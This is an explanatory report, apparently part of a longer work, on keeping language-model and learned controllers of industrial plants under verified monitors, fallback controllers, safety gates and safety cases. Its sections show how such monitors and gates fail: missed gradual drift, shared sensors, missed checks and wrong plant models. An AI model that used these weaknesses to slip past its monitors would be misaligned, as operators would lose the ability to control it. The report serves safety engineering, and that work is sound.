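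The other two cases were versions of a traffic-light program. In both, the verifier let the timers take any value, so it reported that two conflicting green lights could be on together, although the real timers switch on one phase at a time. False alarms like these waste engineers' time but are much less dangerous than a false proof.

Thirteen programs are too few to estimate how often verifiers make such mistakes, and other tools may handle timers correctly. A second verifier with its own translation software would be a useful check, as would ordinary tests of the compiled program. For neural networks, a proof may also assume exact arithmetic, while the PLC rounds numbers.

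### When the specification misses the hazard

A verifier can prove only the properties that someone specifies. The ladder-logic benchmark by Dantas and colleagues includes programs from two public water-system collections that pair normal control programs with malicious versions. An obvious specification for a tank is a valve interlock, which might require the filling valve to close when the tank is full.

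Every malicious program would have satisfied that specification. The attackers did not change the valve logic but added a loop that never ends once a sensor reaches a certain value. The PLC then never completes its scan, so the correct valve logic stops running. To tell the two versions apart, the specification must require every scan to finish. Dantas and colleagues discovered this by reading the added code.

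A specification about the water level might also have exposed the attack, but only if the model included the tank and let water keep flowing while the PLC was stuck. This is a reason to state requirements in terms of what happens in the plant, even though that makes the proof harder.

Engineers can test a specification by deliberately putting faults into a program and checking whether the proof then fails. In *K-ESBMC*, Dantas and colleagues made 60 small changes to two benchmark programs, and 40 of them altered the program's behaviour. The specifications supplied with the programs caught 11 of the 40, or 27%. On a second set of programs, specifications written to observe the feature under test caught 32 of 73, or 44%.

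These percentages make the specifications look worse than they are, because a change in behaviour isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a fault that stops a filling valve from opening can't break a rule about when the valve must stay closed. Still, in both experiments verification succeeded despite most of the faults, so "formally verified" means little without a list of the properties proved.

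Someone also has to turn written requirements into formulas. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020), Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues considered it impossible at the time to turn written standards into specifications that tools could check. Language models can now draft such specifications, but a well-formed draft may still have the wrong meaning. In *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), Li, Luo and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o wrote formal descriptions of planning problems. Software could read 96.1% of them, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. Newer models may well do better, but a person who knows the plant would still have to check the meaning.

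### A language model in the control loop

As of late 2026, no one can prove that a large language model will always diagnose a plant fault correctly. The model is far larger than the networks that current closed-loop proofs cover, and a correct diagnosis is hard to define for every situation. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend verifying the parts around the model that have a precise specification, such as the limits on its actions, instead of the whole model.

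A proof can allow for every output the model might produce, so random sampling is not the main obstacle. Suppose a language model can adjust the heating in the temperature example by at most 0.5 K per hour in either direction. The adjustment acts like an additional disturbance, so the total disturbance lies between −2.5 and 2.5 K per hour. The earlier argument with $B = x^2 - 25$ then proves that the deviation never exceeds 5 K for any language model, even one whose adjustments are always wrong.

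This works because the model has so little influence. A controller meant to rescue a plant from a severe upset needs enough authority to cause one, as GLM-5.2 did in Alhazmi's trials. A proof for Alhazmi's system would have to cover every sequence of permitted actions on the whole nonlinear plant. Verifying a monitor and a fallback controller is easier because both can be simple.

A language model can also write a control program before operation begins, and engineers can then verify that program, which is fixed, often short, and readable. Li and colleagues describe LLM4PLC, a system that returns errors from a compiler and a model checker to the language model. Together with better prompts and additional training, this raised the share of successfully generated PLC programs from 47% to 72%. Zheng and colleagues favour this division of work, in which the language model proposes a program and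 an independent tool checks it. Engineers then have to trust the checker and the specification instead of the language model. But Li and colleagues warn that even a correctly verified program can act unsafely if its information about the plant is wrong, for instance because a sensor has failed.

### What a proof adds to trials

A proof establishes something no number of tests can. The temperature proof covers infinitely many disturbances over unlimited time. It requires the disturbance to stay within 2 K per hour, but it doesn't require an operational profile, so engineers need not know how often the disturbance comes close to that limit.

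The argument against relying on proof is that it moves the doubt to the proof's assumptions. Li and colleagues note that formal guarantees hold only for the specification and system model used. In the earlier reliability calculation with invented numbers, most of the failure probability came from doubt about the simulator and the profile. A proof based on the simulator's plant model could remove the doubt about the profile and the failure probability from other sources, but the doubt about the plant model would remain.

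The value of formal verification depends on what engineers want to prove. For a shutdown program, the specification might require the program to order a valve closed whenever the pressure reading passes a limit. This concerns only the program's inputs and outputs, so the proof needs no model of the chemistry. Sensors can still fail and the translation can still be wrong, but engineers have established ways to examine both, so verifying these programs is usually worth the effort. Proving that a learned controller keeps a reactor's pressure within limits requires a model of reaction rates, cooling and disturbances, which are least certain in severe upsets.

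Even then, engineers know from the proof exactly which numbers matter. They can compare the assumed 2 K per hour with plant records and watch for larger disturbances during operation. They can also repeat the proof with larger disturbances than they expect. If the reactor can safely tolerate a deviation of 12 K, they can assume disturbances of up to 5 K per hour and still show that the deviation stays within 10 K. If it can tolerate only 4 K, they cannot add this margin, and the proof guarantees safety only if disturbances never exceed 2 K per hour.

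## How a verified monitor and a fallback controller limit an unproven one

Engineers can't yet prove that a language model will run a plant safely, but they can put it under the supervision of software simple enough to prove correct. In this arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, the supervising software checks the plant at short intervals and, if necessary, takes control from the language model while there is still time to recover. Engineers then have to verify only a short program and a simple control action, although their proof holds only if the sensors and valves work and the model of the plant is accurate.

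### Three parts with unequal roles

Simplex began as a way to upgrade feedback control and radar systems safely while they were running, even if the new software contained errors. Factories faced the same problem. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) recounts an anecdote about a factory that never installed an improvement that had worked in a pilot plant. The last attempt to change the factory's control program had halted production, and the technician who wrote the program had left. Running the software on three computers and taking the majority output doesn't help. If the factory upgrades one computer, the other two outvote it, and if it upgrades two, they outvote the third even when the new software is wrong.

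Simplex instead gives each program a different job. An unproven main controller normally runs the plant. A simple runtime monitor checks the plant or the proposed action, and switches control to a fallback controller if the plant is about to leave the region where recovery is certain. The fallback controller is simpler than the main one and usually less efficient. Crenshaw (2008) summarises Lui Sha's 2001 paper on Simplex as describing a switch between a high-performance and a high-assurance subsystem.

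Slides on that paper, *Using simplicity to control complexity*, explain the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have two sorting programs, a slow one they have proved correct and a fast one they have not. They can run the fast program first and pass its output to the slow one, which finishes quickly if the list is already in order and repairs it if not. The final list is always correct, though it takes longer to produce if the fast program makes a mistake.

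Only the monitor, the fallback controller and the switch between them need proof. Retraining the main controller would restart a count of failure-free runs, but it would not invalidate this proof. Zheng and colleagues also want engineers to use earlier test results, for instance by setting the monitor's thresholds from failures found in testing.

The monitor has to act well before the plant reaches a limit. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every limit, and recoverable if the fallback controller can keep the plant within the limits from then on. A car travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a wall is in an admissible state, because it has not hit anything, but the state is not recoverable because the car cannot brake in time.

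### A tank that cannot overflow

In an invented example, a tank has a floor area of 2 square metres, and its level must never exceed 3.0 m. The inflow depends on the main controller and upstream equipment, but is at most 0.02 cubic metres per second. A monitor reads the level every 10 seconds. The fallback controller opens a drain that carries 0.03 cubic metres per second, but the drain valve takes 30 seconds to open. The calculation cautiously assumes nothing leaves the tank until the valve is fully open.

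At full inflow, the level rises by 0.01 m per second. If it passes the monitor's threshold just after a check, up to 10 seconds go by before the monitor notices, and another 30 before the drain works. In that time the level can rise by

$$\frac{0.02}{2} \times (10 + 30) = 0.4 \text{ m}.$$

The monitor must therefore open the drain at any reading of 2.6 m or more. Once the drain is open, the level falls by at least 0.005 m per second.

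This argument doesn't depend on how the main controller behaves. The level won't exceed 3.0 m even if the main controller holds the inflow at its maximum or misreads every measurement. But the main controller must not be able to close the drain or stop the monitor, so the switch needs a proof too.

The threshold is 0.1 m below the edge of the recoverable region, which is 2.7 m, the highest level from which the fallback can save the tank. The 0.1 m allows for the wait between checks. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) lists this method and two others, in which the monitor either simulates the proposed action for one step or computes the reachable set for that step. Either of these monitors could let the tank fill almost to 2.7 m if the main controller has nearly closed the inflow valve, but the tank's safety would then depend on the valve obeying the command.

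A safety filter intervenes more gradually. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a framework for automated laboratories, uses a control barrier function, which applies the idea of a barrier certificate to the choice of actions. The filter carries out the permitted action closest to the one that the main controller wants. For the tank, it could limit the inflow $q$ according to the level $L$:

$$q \le 2\gamma\,(3.0 - L),$$

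where 2 is the floor area and $\gamma$ sets how fast the level may approach the limit. If $\gamma$ is 0.01 per second, the permitted inflow falls from 0.02 cubic metres per second at 2.0 m to 0.002 at 2.9 m. The tank can fill almost completely, and the main controller never loses control outright.

The theory behind such filters assumes continuous measurement and control, as *Safe-SDL* acknowledges, but real equipment receives commands at intervals. If $\gamma$ is 0.2 and the filter acts every 10 seconds, it allows full inflow at 2.95 m, and the level reaches 3.05 m before the next check. The filter also fails if the inflow valve sticks open, but the drain would still work.

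### When the plant breaks the assumptions

If the real inflow is 0.025 cubic metres per second, the level can rise by 0.5 m in 40 seconds and reach 3.1 m. Like the temperature proof, this guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true.

A monitor can also check the assumption that the inflow is at most 0.02. If the assumption holds, the level can't rise by more than 0.1 m between checks, so a rise of 0.125 m shows that too much liquid is coming in. This check prevents the level from exceeding the tank's limit only if the excess inflow begins while the level is low enough. If it begins at 1.5 m, the monitor detects it at 1.625 m and opens the drain, and the level peaks at 2.0 m. If it begins just below 2.6 m, the next reading is about 2.725 m and the level still exceeds the tank's limit.

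In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) tried both kinds of check on a simulated ground robot, using a set of tools called VeriPhy. The robot had to follow lines and arcs between waypoints and be within a speed limit at each one. They described its motion with differential equations and proved two theorems. The first is that the robot stays close to its path and obeys the speed limits at the waypoints. The second is that it can always reach the next waypoint, which rules out a monitor that achieves safety by never letting the robot move. The proofs took 868 manual interactions and about 280,000 automatic steps.

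VeriPhy generated the monitor from the model and proved that the monitor's compiled machine code matched the model. The monitor made two checks. The first compared each proposed acceleration with the proved conditions, and the second compared the robot's measured motion with the model's equations. The robot braked if either check failed, but after a failure of the second it braked without the full guarantee, because the proof assumes that the equations hold.

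Four automatic controllers and human drivers drove a robot on three tracks in a driving simulator. The automatic controllers' proposals failed the first check at rates between 0.1% and 4.7%. The check on the equations failed far more often, at rates from about 4% for a slow controller on tight turns to 66% on the fastest track. The robot broke no safety rule in any run, but one controller could not complete the fastest track.

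Bohrer and colleagues' statement that the guarantees apply most of the time is true of the two slower tracks but not the fastest, where the assumptions failed in two-thirds of the checks on the automatic controllers. The clean record on that track is evidence from simulation, like that of any other trial. The guarantees also assume perfect sensing, and the researchers left tests on real hardware for later. The second check is still valuable because it shows when the proof no longer applies. A plant operator would want the same warning if fouling made a reactor recover more slowly than it does in its model.

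### A gate for a language model on a distillation column

Tests of language models on simulated plants have mostly used a different kind of check, which simulates the effect of each proposed action. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, tested the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a simulated distillation column that separates two components. Under the specification, the lighter component should make up 99% of the top product and 1% of the bottom product. Every five minutes, the language model proposed targets for these two percentages, and a model predictive control (MPC) program tried to reach them.

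A rule-based gate examined each proposal first. It copied the state of the simulated column, ran the copy forward for 30 minutes with the new targets, and tested the result against nine limits on compositions, liquid levels, flows and valves. If the copy broke a limit, the gate blocked the proposal and kept the last target it had accepted.

The gate greatly reduced the worst failure. When the feed rose by 20% at one operating point, the model without the gate stopped steering toward the specification in 6 of 10 runs. It used the column's disturbed composition as its new target and moved further and further from the specification. In one example, the gate kept the lighter component just within its limit of 3% of the bottom product, when it was otherwise heading toward 69%. The worst error score, which adds up the deviation from the specification over an hour, fell from 11.46 to 0.77.

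But the gate could not detect the start of the drift. Each early target was only a little worse than the one before, and running at it for 30 minutes did not break any limits. By the time a proposal failed, the last accepted target was already off specification, so the gate held the column there. In an earlier set of runs, the gate also rejected some of the model's attempts to return to the specification, but this did not happen when Rosenthal repeated the runs.

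Adding a one-line clarification to the prompt worked better than the gate. None of ten runs with the clarification and no gate drifted, and their median error was 0.126, compared with 0.486 for the original prompt with the gate. Rosenthal tested the clarification on the failure it was written to fix, so it may not help with other failures.

Most of the gate's interventions had little to do with danger. In 200 runs, it blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals, with these results:

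| What happened after the block | Number of blocks |
|---|---|
| The specification replaced a target that differed from it | 318 |
| The specification replaced itself | 221 |
| The run ended because the gate had no earlier target to use | 51 |

Of the 590 blocks, 534 came from one badly placed limit. The top product's purity target of 99% was also its upper limit, and the column tended to settle up to 0.06 percentage points above it. Rosenthal counts the 318 replacements as corrections of harmful proposals, but at least 262 of them must also have come from this limit (this calculation is not in the study). The gate did improve control in these cases, but largely by accident, since a top product slightly purer than its target is not a hazard.

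At one operating point where the model behaved well without the gate, the gate rejected the specification itself at the start of all 50 runs, and none went further. As a first remedy, Rosenthal suggests setting the target slightly inside the limit.

The study also can't show how the gate would perform with a wrong plant model, because the gate used an exact copy of the simulated column. The gate's built-in error was assuming a constant feed. Rosenthal points out that the reported detection rate of 100% follows from the definition of an unsafe proposal.

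A gate also doesn't justify using a language model where an ordinary controller does better. Without the gate, the model's error in handling disturbances was about ten times that of MPC with fixed targets. The model did better only when the column had to reach its specification from unusual operating conditions, where its error was about a third of MPC's.

### One simulated future or all permitted ones

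A forward simulation of the tank can miss the effect of a sudden rise in inflow. Suppose the level is 2.65 m and the inflow is zero. A simulation that holds the inflow constant predicts a level of 2.65 m however far ahead it runs, so the check leaves the drain closed. If the inflow then jumps to its maximum, the level is 2.75 m at the next check and peaks at 3.05 m. The proved monitor would have opened the drain earlier, because it allows for the largest permitted inflow at every moment.

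The proved rule also covers sequences of actions. It keeps the plant in states from which the fallback can still recover, so no series of allowed actions can lead out of them. Simulating one action at a time shows only whether that action causes trouble within the simulated period. Rosenthal's gate let the column drift for this reason, and Alhazmi's checker let through actions that contributed to trips.

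| | Proved check | Forward simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Futures covered | All that the assumptions permit | Only the simulated one |
| Series of allowed actions | Stays within the recoverable region | Can drift to a state with no way back |
| Plant model | Usually simple, with margins for error | As detailed as the simulator |
| Likely weakness | Intervenes earlier than necessary | Misses a change that comes after the check |

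Forward simulation is still useful because it may be impossible to compute a recoverable region for a nonlinear column with 82 state variables. Engineers can make the simulation more demanding by testing several disturbances instead of one and ending each run with the fallback in control to see whether it can still recover. They can also add simple limits on the total change. In Rosenthal's study, a rule that kept targets close to the operator's specification would have stopped the drift much earlier.

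Researchers also disagree about how much engineers must prove in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that puts most of the verification effort into the fallback, monitor and decision logic, and another that requires no assumptions about the fallback's safety. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) mentions methods that verify whole sequences of commands during operation and use a stored safe sequence if the check runs out of time. These methods don't need a fallback proved safe for every situation, but the computer must finish a harder calculation before each deadline, and the result still depends on the plant model.

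Developers sometimes use the name Simplex for a looser arrangement. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) say their company's system applies the pattern to a hierarchy of learned agents, with a rules engine as the monitor and a validated solver or algorithm as the trusted part. Validation against data does not prove the trusted part correct. Their strongest results come from airflow simulation and space operations, and they describe several reactor-control mechanisms as research targets.

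### A robot that stops near obstacles

The simplest fallback is to stop. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) uses this fallback on a wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. Unproven navigation software steers the robot, while a small program reads a laser distance sensor and sends a stop command if an obstacle is within 5 cm. An override program normally passes on the navigation software's speed commands, but after a stop command it replaces them with zero.

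The researchers used model checking to prove that whenever the small program records the robot as too close to an obstacle, it eventually records the robot as stopped. The written requirement was to stop immediately, but the tool could not express a deadline. At half a metre per second, the robot would cover 5 cm in a tenth of a second, so a proof that it eventually stops doesn't rule out a collision. The program also records the robot as stopped once it has sent the order, without measuring whether the wheels have stopped.

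A second proof shows that a stop order always takes priority over a speed command in a model of the override program's logic. The proof does not cover the Python code on the robot.

The tests covered some of what the proofs left out. In the laboratory, the robot stopped whenever it detected an obstacle within the threshold, even when the researchers moved obstacles during the mission. In simulation, the robot stopped so often that the researchers adjusted the navigation software, and some stops still occurred. But the navigation and safety software shared a laser sensor and a computer, so one fault could have disabled both. Benjumea and colleagues want to separate the two systems fully in a final version. They also point out that stopping beside a hazard does not make the robot safe.

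### Failures of the monitor and the fallback

A verified monitor can still receive a wrong measurement. If the tank's gauge reads 0.2 m low, the monitor opens the drain when the level is already 0.2 m above the threshold, and the level can reach 3.2 m. If the gauge sticks at 2.0 m, the monitor never acts. Engineers can allow for a known error by lowering the threshold, but to protect against a stuck gauge they need a second measurement, preferably of a different type. A monitor that shares its sensors with the main controller is least useful when a fault in those sensors causes the controller to fail.

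The monitor must also run on time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the monitor and fallback execute correctly in every control cycle, and that a fault in the operating system can stop them. One missed check lets the tank level rise another 0.1 m, enough to exceed the limit. Engineers can run the monitor on separate hardware, or design the drain valve to open by itself if the monitor's signal stops.

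The fallback itself may be unsafe in an abnormal state. If a blockage halves the drain's capacity, the tank can keep filling even with the drain open. If the inflow stops instead, the open drain empties the tank from 2.6 m in about three minutes, which could damage a pump or expose a heater. The fallback therefore also needs a lower limit on the level. In a reactor cooled partly by cold feed, a fallback that shuts off the feed removes some of the cooling.

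Some machines have one manoeuvre that works in most emergencies. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes a system that prevents aircraft from hitting the ground, always by rolling the aircraft and pulling up. A chemical plant may need different responses to a leak, a loss of cooling and a blocked outlet, so the monitor has to choose between several fallbacks. The method for choosing must then be proven too, and it depends on diagnosing the fault, the difficult task that the language model was supposed to perform.

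Caution also has drawbacks. If the drain took three minutes to open instead of 30 seconds, the monitor would have to act at 1.1 m, leaving nearly two-thirds of the tank's permitted height unused. A faster valve would help more than a better main controller. In a real plant, a fallback that stops production too readily causes extra shutdowns and startups, which carry their own risks.

The monitor also needs a rule for returning control. If it returns control as soon as the level drops below 2.6 m, the main controller may refill the tank at once, causing the drain valve to open and close repeatedly. Waiting until the level falls to 2.0 m gives at least a minute between interventions.

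*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes blending the two controllers' commands instead of switching suddenly, which can make the change less abrupt. But the tank's proof assumes a fully open drain. With a half-open drain carrying 0.015 cubic metres per second and an inflow of 0.02, the level would still rise, so the blended control would need its own proof.

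## How proofs, trials and shutdown systems are combined in a safety case

A plant owner who wants to put an autonomous controller in charge of a reactor needs a safety case, a single argument that covers the controller, its monitor, the operators and the shutdown equipment. The argument starts from a claim about harm, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Breaking it up helps because a proof, a simulation trial and a plant record support different claims, and it lets an inspector see which claims depend mostly on judgement.

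### The claims under the top claim

Consider a hypothetical reactor whose vessel could burst if the pressure rose well past the trip point. The owner's top claim is that, with the autonomous controller running, the vessel will burst less than once in 10,000 years (an illustrative target). The case for it might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence that can support it | Assumption left open |
|---|---|---|
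| The owner knows the important causes of high pressure | Hazard study, records of past upsets, failures found by falsification | Nobody has overlooked a cause |
| The controller drives the pressure to the trip point at most once in 11 years | Simulation trials on randomly drawn upsets, then a log of trips in service | The simulator and the mix of upsets match the plant |
| The monitor and fallback stop at least nine in ten of the controller's errors before that point | Proof of their logic, tests of the real sensor and valve | Disturbances stay within the proved bounds |
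| Operators respond to the pressure alarm in time at least nine times in ten | Control-room trial with licensed crews | Crews are as alert after a quiet year as in a trial |
| The trip fails at most 5 times in 1,000 demands | Failure records of its parts, regular tests, model checking of its logic | The records suit this plant and its maintenance |
| No single fault both misleads the controller and disables the trip | Design review, separate sensors, valves and power supplies | Nobody has overlooked a shared cause |
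| The other claims stay true after changes | Repeated tests and proofs, control over software updates | Someone notices every change that matters |

Formal proof covers only the logic of the monitor and the trip, and neither proofs nor trials can show that the list of causes is complete.

Doubts about separate claims also add up. If the owner is 95% confident in each of the seven claims, and the top claim needs all of them, confidence in the top claim could be as low as 65%. A case is more robust if it still meets the target when one claim fails, for example because the trip is good enough without help from the operators.

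### The arithmetic for one hazard

How often the vessel bursts depends first on how often the controller drives the pressure to the trip point. The limit mentioned earlier for ordinary control systems, 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, applies here. According to the guidance to IEC 61511 printed by the Bureau of Indian Standards, this limit applies to each hazard separately and covers the sensor and valve as well as the software. The limit comes from the 2003 edition, and IEC revised the standard in 2016. Kenexis, a functional-safety consultancy, still describes the limit as a hard floor, but calls the clause probably the most argued-over sentence in the standard.

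A year has 8,760 hours, so the lowest rate the owner may assume is

$$10^{-5} \times 8760 \approx 0.088 \text{ dangerous failures per year}.$$

If each of these failures calls on the trip, and the trip fails 5 times in 1,000 demands, the vessel is left unprotected

$$0.088 \times 0.005 \approx 4.4 \times 10^{-4} \text{ times per year},$$

or about once in 2,300 years. That misses the target of 10⁻⁴ by a factor of 4.4. The owner has several ways to close the gap:

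| Change | Result per year | What the owner must show |
|---|---|---|
| A better trip, failing 1.1 times in 1,000 demands | 9.6 × 10⁻⁵ | Better parts, duplicate parts or more frequent tests |
| An alarm, with operators who fail one time in ten | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ | A separate sensor, a written response, enough time and training |
| A monitor and fallback that fail one time in ten | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ | Their own sensor, computer and valve |
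| A controller that calls on the trip 0.02 times a year | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | Compliance with the standard for safety systems |
| A vessel that survives four in five overpressures | 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ | Test pressure, corrosion allowance and inspections |

The operator's failure probability is the least certain figure. Operators probably fail more often in the upsets that defeat the controller, for the reasons given three sections earlier. If they failed half the time in those upsets, the result would be 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, and the safety case would again miss its target.

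A verified monitor gets less credit in a safety case than its proof might suggest, because proving the logic doesn't make the sensor, computer or valve more reliable. Under the guidance, an owner can claim that a system reduces risk by a factor of up to 10 without building it to the safety standard. To claim a larger reduction, the owner has to meet the standard for the hardware as well as the logic.

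Claiming a lower failure rate for the controller itself is the hardest option to support. A rate of 0.02 dangerous failures a year is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in the SIL 1 band, so the controller would have to be treated as a safety system. By the zero-failure rule, the owner would need about 150 years of operation without a dangerous failure to support this rate at 95% confidence.

The vessel's strength can add protection because, according to the guidance, pressure above the design value often causes only a leak. If the owner relies on this, they must record the assumption. Otherwise, someone may later cut back the corrosion inspections without knowing that the safety case depends on them.

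The 10⁻⁵ figure does not automatically apply to a new controller. HSE wants designers to consider the failure rates and failure modes of ordinary control systems that could place more demands on the safety system. There are decades of plant records for conventional control loops but practically none for language models. If the plant has ten upsets a year and Alhazmi's 39 clean runs were random draws from them, which is a very generous assumption, the 7.4% bound would allow 0.74 demands on the trip each year, and the result would be 37 times the target. About 340 clean, randomly drawn runs, the number calculated earlier, would lower the bound to 0.088 demands a year, provided the simulator is accurate.

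### When the controller calls on the trip too often

Multiplying the demand rate by the probability of failure on demand is accurate only if demands are rare. When a shutdown valve fails, it usually sticks, and nobody notices until the next test or demand. Let $\lambda$ be the rate of such failures and $T$ the time between tests. A failed valve stays undetected for half the interval on average, so the probability of failure on demand is about $\lambda T/2$. With yearly tests and one failure in 100 years, this gives the 5 in 1,000 used above.

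Now suppose that $D$ demands a year arrive at random. An accident happens if at least one demand arrives between the valve's failure and the next test. When valve failures are rare, the accident frequency is approximately

$$\lambda\left(1 - \frac{1 - e^{-DT}}{DT}\right).$$

| Demands per year | Simple multiplication | With the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.088 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 | 5.0 × 10⁻³ | 3.7 × 10⁻³ |
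| 12 | 6.0 × 10⁻² | 9.2 × 10⁻³ |

With a demand every month, almost every valve failure leads to an accident, because a demand nearly always comes before the next test. The accident frequency is then close to the valve's own failure rate of 0.01 a year, about a hundred times the target. More frequent testing also helps much less. Monthly tests would cut the accident frequency to a twelfth if demands were rare, but with a demand every month, only to about 40% of its level with yearly tests.

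The hourly SIL bands therefore apply above about one demand a year. The guidance warns against converting one measure into the other, because the owner could specify too weak a trip. The valve in this example, for instance, is within the SIL 2 band for rare demands, but its failure rate of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour is only within the hourly SIL 1 band. A controller that calls on the trip every month in effect lowers it from SIL 2 to SIL 1, even though the trip itself is unchanged.

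The owner can check for this in service. According to the guidance, plants should periodically compare the rate of demands on the safety system with the rate assumed in its design, and may need a higher SIL if demands are more frequent than assumed. If the true rate were 0.088 a year, the chance of two or more demands in the first year would be only about 1 in 280, so two would be a strong reason to take the controller out of service and revise the case. A year without any demand would be weak evidence of a low rate, since there is a 37% chance of that even if the true rate is one a year.

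Sharing an instrument between the controller and the trip can add more risk than frequent demands on the trip. The guidance describes a level sensor that serves both the controller and the high-level trip. If the sensor fails with a low reading, the controller opens the filling valve and the trip doesn't detect the rising level. When the controller and trip share a part, the owner has to add that part's dangerous failure rate directly to the total. A shared pressure sensor that fails dangerously once in 100 years would raise the example's result from 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ to about 1.04 × 10⁻², about 24 times as high.

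An autonomous controller can still use the trip's measurements. If the trip has several sensors, the guidance allows the control system to read them through isolators. Using the middle of three readings can reduce the demands on the trip, according to the guidance. The controller must have no way to send anything back to the trip.

Shared causes of failure also limit the benefit of adding a second shutdown system. In one of the guidance's examples, a computer-based system reduces the risk by a factor of about 3,300. A second copy would not reduce it by the same factor again, because the same programming mistake or blocked pipe could defeat both. A simple relay circuit that reduces the risk by a factor of 130 by itself is a better second system, because it has less in common with the computer. Even then, the combined reduction is somewhat less than the product of the two factors, about 430,000.

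### Why the trip carries most of the burden

A better controller removes only one of the causes of high pressure that the trip protects against. Under the guidance, owners should count demands on the trip from startup, shutdown, maintenance errors, manual control and the loss of services such as cooling water and power. If these cause one demand every ten years at the example plant, the trip would fail to stop 5 × 10⁻⁴ demands a year, and the plant would miss its target even with a perfect controller.

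A trip is also much easier to specify and test, because it has only one narrow job. HSE favours simple technical solutions over complex ones for this kind of protection. One reason HSE gives for keeping the trip separate is that engineers can then change the control system without meeting the stricter requirements for safety systems. This matters more for learned controllers, which developers may want to update every few months. But HSE also warns that uncontrolled changes to the control system can increase the demands on the trip.

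The aviation standard DO-178C supports the earlier objection to giving software a failure rate. Daniels and Tudor point out that it does not let developers derive a failure rate from the level of care required in developing a program. If the objection is right, the figure of 10⁻⁵ per hour is best understood as a convention that stops owners from relying on unproven software, not as a measurement of the software. The arithmetic still works with such a convention as long as the real controller is no worse than the figure, which is why the log of demands is so important.

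A trip is useful only where stopping is safe and fast enough. The guidance mentions burners and turbine speed control as cases where protection systems may not cover every controller failure. In such cases, the controller is itself a safety system and must meet the standard, which no language model is likely to do soon.

### What regulators ask for

IEC 61511 binds an owner only where a law, licence or contract requires it. The HSE page is guidance for judging the safety reports that the most hazardous British sites must submit by law. Neither was written with learned controllers in mind, so the nuclear regulators' recent work on AI is also relevant.

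In October 2024, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published an assessment of how well its rules deal with AI. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the Southwest Research Institute wrote it. The assessment covered the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and found the framework generally sufficient, though more guidance might help in some areas. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) reports that Matt Dennis, a senior data scientist at the agency, said in early 2025 that the rules "are fairly flexible enough to adapt".

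This finding concerns the rules and has no legal force of its own. A rule that requires evidence of safety can apply to a language model even if nobody can produce that evidence. Follow-up has been gradual. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025), a set of slides from September 2025, covers the NRC staff's deliberations on guidance and a recommended path forward. In September 2026, the agency held another workshop on the use of AI across the nuclear sector.

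The joint paper by the American, British and Canadian regulators, published in September 2024, is advice. The NRC describes it as a set of guiding principles for the safe and secure use of AI in nuclear applications, and *Guidelines cover AI use in the nuclear sector* (Himmelstein, 2024) calls the principles high-level. An owner can use them to plan a safety case, but still has to agree with the regulator on how much evidence is enough.

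The most concrete American text on autonomous operation is a proposal, the NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors with Comparable Risk Profiles*, published in the Federal Register on 1 May 2026. It would create a new set of rules, Part 57. In its summary, the NRC says that applicants could include design features and programmes for off-site or autonomous operation, and that staffing requirements would reflect a smaller role for operators. In *NRC Part 57*, the blogger genathekernel takes this to mean that one licensed operator could in theory run a whole fleet of reactors remotely.

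To qualify, a reactor would have to limit the harm from an accident, regardless of what controls it. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* lists the main conditions. The radiation dose at the site boundary must stay within 1 rem in an accident, about what an average American receives from natural background radiation in three years. The reactor may also hold no more than 10 tonnes of uranium, thorium and plutonium.

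These conditions reduce what the safety case must prove about the controller, because the owner can tolerate much more doubt about the software if even the worst accident would cause only a small dose outside the fence. The safety case then depends more on the accident analysis, which an applicant may base on the worst credible accident, leaving out physically unrealistic ones. With an autonomous controller, the analyst should also count unusual command sequences as credible unless something independent of the controller blocks them. Few chemical plants could qualify under a comparable rule, because many hold enough toxic or flammable material to harm people beyond the fence.

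The NRC asked for comments by 15 June 2026 on topics including remote and autonomous operation. The rule was apparently still a proposal in late October. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* describes a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under President Trump's 2025 order to speed up licensing.

That other rule, which is final, lets developers support an application for a commercial licence with results from reactors in federal demonstration programmes, but they must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. An owner who cites a controller's good record at another plant should do the same. Daniels and Tudor illustrate the risk with the first Ariane 5 rocket, where software reused from Ariane 4 failed under different flight conditions.

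British nuclear practice, which assesses the development of safety software separately from the finished product, would suit autonomous systems. A safety case for the inspection robot with the verified stopping program could rely on the proof for the stopping logic and on laboratory tests for the sensor and wheels. The navigation software would then need little assurance, provided engineers had fully separated it from the stopping system. This kind of case is much easier to make for a robot that can stop safely than for a reactor that must be kept cool.

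### ARIA's gatekeeper and its change of plan

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding an attempt to make safety cases rely far more on proofs. Its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives a budget of £59 million. The original plan, from early 2024, centred on a "gatekeeper" that would let a powerful AI system act only through a process people can verify.

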